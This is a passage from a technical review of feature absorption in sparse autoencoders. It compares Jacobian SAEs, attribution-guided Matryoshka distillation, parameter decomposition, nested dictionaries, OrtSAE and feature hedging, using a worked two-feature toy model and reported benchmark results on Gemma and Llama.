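| Parent-plus-child | Parent-plus-child | 2.00 |
| Absorbed | Parent-plus-child | 1.41 |
| Parent-plus-child | Absorbed | 1.41 |
| Absorbed | Absorbed | 1.00 |

When only the parent is present, the sum is 1 in every case. So the penalty favours absorption in either SAE, and favours it most in both, because a single connection between the merged latents then replaces two.

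In the second row, multiplying each derivative by the input latent's activation would restore the tie. The merged latent has an activation of 1.41, so each unit of activation contributes less of each direction. This makes the derivatives smaller without reducing the effects.

Farnik and colleagues mainly used Pythia-410M, with 32 active latents per token and 300 million training tokens. A moderate penalty weight greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, while reconstruction and the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same.

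They also compared the trained model with a copy that had random weights. The Jacobian was sparser for the trained model, and the penalty increased its sparsity more. They conclude that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned. This is evidence of structure in the MLP's computation, but it doesn't show which code the dictionaries use for a parent and child, since either code can have sparse connections.

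Derivatives describe only small changes, while absorption involves a latent switching off completely, but this seems not to be a serious problem here. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs.

The input SAE reconstructs an ordinary activation, so the usual absorption tests should apply to it without the complications that arise for transcoders. But the current implementation works only for MLPs like those in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most absorption measurements have used Gemma 2 and Llama, which have gated MLPs that the method does not yet support.

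### Attribution combined with nesting

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* is the only work here that reports an absorption result. It starts from a Matryoshka SAE, whose first few latents must also reconstruct the activation without the rest. The procedure tries to find a small core of useful latents and then reuses them in new dictionaries:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in its smallest nested dictionary by the size of its attribution to the next-token loss.
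2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the new core.
3. Start a new SAE with the core's encoder directions copied and frozen. Reset everything else, including the whole decoder.
4. Repeat for seven cycles and keep the latents selected in both of the last two.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, this left a core of 197 latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes training new SAEs around that core at six sparsity levels. These SAEs had better absorption scores on SAEBench than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. The paper reports the scores only in charts.

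Nesting alone cannot explain the improvement, because the baseline was nested too. But the new SAEs differ from the baseline in several ways besides the use of attribution. Each training cycle minimises reconstruction error over the nested dictionaries, with no attribution term in the loss, and uses attribution only to choose which latents carry over to the next cycle.

In the main version, the core latents are exempt from the limit on how many latents can fire. This exemption could reduce absorption by itself. If the parent latent is in the core and the child latent is not, firing both on a child input counts as one latent toward the limit, the same as firing only the child, so absorption doesn't free a place for another latent. The paper also tests a version in which the limit covers the core and finds the same overall trends, so the exemption is probably not the whole explanation.

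Freezing the encoder could also affect absorption. In the two-feature model, absorption changes the parent latent's encoder vector from $u$ to $u-c$, which stops the latent from firing on child inputs. Freezing the vector at $u$ prevents this change, and adjusting the bias can't silence the latent only on child inputs, because $u$ responds equally to the parent with and without the child. Freezing the vector at $u-c$ would preserve any absorption already present.

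The frozen directions come from SAEs trained with a budget of 320 active latents, and the new SAEs use budgets as low as 20. Absorption tends to be rarer when more latents can fire, so the core may bring encoder directions that are relatively free of absorption into sparser SAEs. Any sensible rule for choosing latents might have the same effect.

The attribution score gives little reason to expect clean parent latents. The score is a high quantile of a latent's attribution across tokens (0.99 in the paper's example). A latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short" would have almost the same 99th percentile as one that does. Taken literally, this quantile is also zero for any latent that fires on less than 1% of the sampled tokens, so the rule selects for frequency as well as influence.

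The paper includes a control with a random core of the same size as the distilled one. During training, the SAE almost stopped using the random core but kept using the distilled one. This shows that the selected directions are useful, but the comparison measures how often the core fires, not absorption. To isolate the effect of attribution, one would choose a core of the same size by another rule, such as firing frequency, freeze it in the same way and compare the absorption scores.

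### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts instead of learning a dictionary for its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which represents the weights as a sum of components trained with three losses. The faithfulness loss penalises any difference between this sum and the original weights. For the minimality loss, APD estimates each component's attribution to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the components with the highest attributions, and compares the result with the original output. The simplicity loss favours active components of low rank, which read from and write to few directions.

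Braun and colleagues argue that the faithfulness loss overcomes feature splitting. Their example is a layer that applies a single linear map. A transcoder can keep adding narrower latents to describe this map, because nothing limits how often it repeats the same response. APD would use one component, because repeated copies would not add up to the original weights.

The argument resembles the connection charge, since it makes repeating the parent's connection costly. In the two-feature model, however, the requirement to add up to the original weights does not rule out absorption. Suppose that a layer responds to the parent with $w_p$ and to the child with $w_c$, so that its weight matrix is

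$$W = w_p u^\top + w_c c^\top.$$

The obvious decomposition has one component for each feature, $w_p u^\top$ and $w_c c^\top$. But the following two components also add up to $W$:

$$w_p\,(u-c)^\top \quad\text{and}\quad (w_p+w_c)\,c^\top.$$

When only the parent is present, the first of these writes $w_p$ and the second writes nothing. On a child input, the first writes nothing, because $(u-c)\cdot(u+c)=0$, and the second writes $w_p+w_c$. One component is therefore enough for every input, as in the absorbed code. With the toy frequencies, this decomposition uses an average of 0.25 components per input, compared with 0.30 for the obvious decomposition.

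The faithfulness loss is zero for both decompositions, but the simplicity loss can differ. Braun and colleagues would ideally penalise rank, which would also favour the absorbed version because it uses one rank-one component on a child input instead of two. In practice, they penalise the singular values of the active components, raised to a power between 0 and 1. If $w_p$ and $w_c$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the absorbed components have singular values of 1.41 instead of 1. At the toy frequencies, the simplicity loss is then higher for the absorbed version when the power is above about 0.53.

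More children strengthen this effect. With $n$ children, the parent component must subtract every child's direction, so its singular value grows to $\sqrt{n+1}$. If ten children split the same 5% of inputs between them and never occur together, the simplicity loss favours the obvious decomposition at any power above about 0.18. The requirement that the components add up to the original weights helps only indirectly, by forcing the parent component to make these subtractions.

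Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors, although in the model with computations spread over two layers, more components combined two mechanisms that should have been separate. These experiments don't test absorption. In the first model, for instance, the inputs are sparse sums of separate features with no stated hierarchy, and an ordinary SAE also recovers independent features in the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues. APD is so far suitable only for toy models because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its training settings.

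*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also decomposes weights but replaces gradient attributions with random interventions. The method predicts how important each part of the weights is for a given input, masks the parts by random amounts that depend on the prediction, and looks for the smallest set needed to produce the output. In one toy model, 50 parts were all active on every input feature, and the paper interprets them as a single component of rank 50. Braun and colleagues would expect this outcome for a map that the network uses as a whole.

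Random masking would not expose the absorbed decomposition above. On each input, the component that isn't needed writes nothing, so masking it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. A search for the smallest necessary set would again favour the decomposition that uses 0.25 components per input over the one that uses 0.30.

No one seems to have published an absorption measurement for either method of parameter decomposition. A small change to the existing toy models would provide one. A researcher could make one input feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) is present, retrain the network, and check whether the parent's component is still needed when the child is present.

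## Nested dictionaries: a remedy that does not look downstream

The clearest measured reductions in absorption come from Matryoshka SAEs, whose training does not account for later computation. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They are named after Russian nesting dolls because each SAE contains several smaller dictionaries.

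### The nested loss

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order. For each size $m$ in a list $M$, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},\qquad \hat a_m = b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i\le m} f_i\,d_i.$$

On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The BatchTopK rule chooses the active latents once, so all five reconstructions use the same latent activations. An auxiliary term discourages latents that never fire. The training objective is still local, since it does not account for effects downstream in the model.

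Nesting nevertheless changes which code has the lower loss in the two-feature model. Suppose the smaller dictionary contains only the parent latent and the full dictionary contains both latents. On a child input, the activation is $u+c$. If the parent latent fires, the smaller dictionary outputs $u$, leaving a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the smaller dictionary outputs zero, leaving a squared error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly in both cases, so the parent latent's failure to fire adds 1 to the loss.

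With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ on each dictionary, full absorption reduces the penalty on a child input by $2\lambda$ but adds 1 to the smaller dictionary's error, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At the weight in the original toy experiment, 0.00003, the added error is about 17,000 times the reduction in penalty. Partial absorption of degree $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the smaller dictionary's error, and the loss is lowest when $\delta = \lambda$, which is practically zero at that weight.

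This comparison doesn't depend on how common the child is, because the increase and decrease in loss both occur on child inputs. A penalty on connections, by contrast, protected only children within a limited range of frequencies. The child's length doesn't affect the increase either, since a longer child adds the same amount to both errors.

With a firing budget, absorption lets another latent fire in the parent's place. Suppose the parent is in the first of five groups and the child is in the last. The parent's absence then adds 1 to the error of each of the four smaller dictionaries. To outweigh this, a replacement latent from the last group would have to reduce the full dictionary's error by more than 4. A replacement from the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, so it would have to reduce the error of each by more than 0.8.

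Nesting gives no protection if parent and child are in the same group, because every dictionary then contains both latents or neither. Bussmann and colleagues' results with other groupings are consistent with this. Absorption was worse with three groups, where the smallest dictionary had 8,192 latents, than with five. It was slightly better with ten groups, where the smallest dictionary had 384 latents, but the model's predictions and the interpretability scores got worse.

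A frequent child could well end up in its parent's group, because early places go to directions that remove a lot of squared error. If the parent has length 1 and the child has length $\ell$ and is present on a share $q$ of the parent's inputs, their average squared lengths on those inputs are 1 and $q\ell^2$. At $\ell = 8.3$, the ratio that fits Gemma's latent for "short", the child matches the parent once $q$ reaches about 1.5%. A very common word such as "she" might exceed that share, and its latent could then still absorb the first-letter feature.

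### Absorption at matched width and sparsity

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nesting on artificial activations with a tree of 20 features. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents fired whether or not a child was present, unlike those of the ordinary SAE. Nesting may not explain the whole difference, because the training details list a sparsity control only for the Matryoshka SAE. This control steers sparsity towards the true average of 1.23 features per input, which would itself reduce the pressure to absorb.

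Another experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for both names and also a latent for female names without such gaps.

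The main comparison is on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. Absorption, as measured by SAEBench, was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Splitting was also lower in the Matryoshka SAE, which needed an average of one main latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

The nested dictionaries reconstructed the activations somewhat worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller than expected from the reconstruction error, and at higher L0 values nested and standard dictionaries preserved the predictions about equally well.

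Karvonen and colleagues report the same ranking in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven types, but recovered less of the model's loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 below 100. This is not an independent replication, because the baselines in the Matryoshka paper come from the SAEBench collection and the two papers share authors.

### Penalising similar directions

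Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, keep a single dictionary and penalise similarity between decoder directions. They add this term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE with $m$ latents:

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2.$$

Comparing every pair of latents would take too long, so each training step randomly splits them into chunks of 8,192 and finds each latent's most similar direction within its chunk.

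In the two-feature model, this penalty favours the parent-plus-child code. The absorbed code's two directions have a cosine of 0.71, so their average squared cosine is 0.5, while the parent-plus-child code's directions are at right angles, so theirs is 0. The penalty applies to the dictionary rather than to each input, much like a penalty on connections.

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Absorption | Variance explained |
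|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | BatchTopK | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | OrtSAE | 0.070 | 76.2% |

All six dictionaries have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. OrtSAE reduces absorption by more than half and lowers explained variance by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption further but lower explained variance by three to five points. In the table, the Matryoshka result also holds for separately trained dictionaries, at another layer and on a larger model.

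Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE reduced absorption by 0.17, or 65%, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which implies a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09. But their test of different chunk sizes, at the same layer and L0, gives values between 0.15 and 0.20, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from general latents firing where they previously did not. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction. Among 8,191 random directions in Gemma's activation space, the one closest to a given latent would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, so the penalty would hardly act on a case like "short".

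The score may exaggerate the improvement because it counts even slight overlaps with the probe direction. If the main latent's direction is close to the probe's, pushing other latents away from the main latent also removes their small overlaps with the probe. The score would then improve even if the main latent missed as many words as before. Counting the missed words would show whether it misses fewer.

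The choice of which directions to compare is important. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a separate reconstruction loss for its top-level latents with a penalty that pushes each one's encoder direction to be orthogonal to the others' decoder directions. In the two-feature model, this penalty can't detect absorption. For any degree $\delta$,

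$$(u-\delta c)\cdot(c+\delta u)=\delta-\delta=0,$$

and the child's encoder direction, $c$, is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction, $u$. If that method reduces absorption, the top-level reconstruction loss is the more likely cause.

### The objection from hedging

The main objection to Matryoshka SAEs, made by Chanin and colleagues in *Feature Hedging*, is that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, in which a latent mixes in features that have no latent of their own. The smaller dictionaries are narrow SAEs, which are prone to hedging.

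Hedging in ordinary SAEs was measured by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, a range that includes the smallest nested dictionary in the Gemma experiment.

In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which such links use. It had evidently been reconstructing part of the more specific feature.

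The two-feature model shows why nesting causes this. Let the parent latent write $u+sc$ on every parent input, and let the child latent supply the rest of $c$ when the child is present. If $q$ is the share of parent inputs that contain the child and $\beta$ is the weight on the smaller dictionary's error, the squared error is lowest at

$$s=\frac{\beta q}{\beta+1-q}.$$

With the toy frequencies, $q$ is 0.2, so an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE mixes in about 0.11 of the child. This amount approaches 0.20 as $\beta$ grows and is zero only at $\beta=0$, where the model is an ordinary SAE.

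When the hierarchy is strict, this harms a detector less than absorption does. The parent latent still fires on every child input, and the child never occurs alone to cause a false positive. If the features are only correlated, a parent latent with some of the child in its encoder can fire on the child when the parent is absent. This harms edits in either case, because switching off the parent latent also removes part of the child.

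As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. They observe that absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder while hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, with each child present on 15% of the parent's inputs, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. By the formula above, the remaining mixture at that weight is about 0.03 of each child.

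Matryoshka SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B with five nested sizes and ten random seeds per setting, with the loss weight multiplied by a constant factor at each step down in size. A factor of about 0.75 beat both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, while absorption remained low. Removal of spurious correlations instead improved with higher factors, and the paper has no explanation for this. The results also showed that a single weight can't always balance the two faults for every feature.

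Bussmann and colleagues also tried unequal weights, but they preferred equal ones because the unequal weights worsened absorption. The two findings are compatible because their weighting is much steeper. It weights each dictionary by the number of latents it adds, so with the usual five sizes, the smallest dictionary would get about a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. With a factor of 0.75, it gets about a third.

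They also tried blocking the larger dictionaries' errors from influencing the earlier latents, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing, the removal of spurious correlations and the model's predictions got worse, as expected if hedging had increased. Equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs still beat ordinary ones on most tests of whether latents isolate concepts. On those tests, any hedging they add seems to do less harm than the faults they remove.

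### Changing the target and changing the charge

Nested dictionaries and OrtSAE both penalize absorption. In a nested dictionary, absorption worsens the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which raises the loss. In OrtSAE, the penalty falls on the child latent for repeating part of its parent's direction. End-to-end SAEs and transcoders change only the objective for the full reconstruction, so they add no such penalty.

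This difference fits the measurements. Nesting reduced absorption on both models in the table, while neither end-to-end training nor skip transcoders did so consistently. A local objective can therefore avoid much of the absorption without information about later layers.

Nesting can't provide evidence that the network uses the general feature, because it favours any broad direction that removes a lot of squared error.

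The two changes could be combined in a nested transcoder, whose first latents would have to predict an MLP's output without the later ones. The table repeats the four possible MLP responses to a child input. The smaller dictionary contains only the parent latent, which writes $v_1$. The errors are calculated from the toy model.

| MLP's output on a child input | Smaller dictionary's error if the parent latent fires | Error if it is silent |
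|---|---|---|
| $v_1$: the child makes no difference | 0 | 1 |
| $v_1+v_2$: the child adds a response | 1 | 2 |
| $v_2$: the child's response replaces the parent's | 2 | 1 |
| $0$: the child cancels the parent's response | 1 | 0 |

In all four cases, the correct behaviour has the lower error. The nested loss would discourage gaps due to absorption but allow those that reflect the MLP's computation.

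A nested end-to-end SAE would instead protect only general features that matter enough to the output, which may exclude first letters on ordinary text. If the output's sensitivity to the parent is $g_u$, a gap adds about $g_u/2$ to the smaller dictionary's KL divergence and saves $2\lambda$, so absorption would still lower the loss for parents with $g_u$ below $4\lambda$. This estimate is rough because it assumes small errors, and a small dictionary leaves large ones.

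No published experiment seems to have measured absorption in a dictionary that combines nesting with a downstream-aware loss. The Sparse Transformer study included Matryoshka transcoders but scored only their match to neurons, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses attribution to select latents but trains on nested reconstruction error. A direct test would compare four dictionaries of equal width and L0 for the same MLP: an SAE on its output and a transcoder, each with and without nesting.
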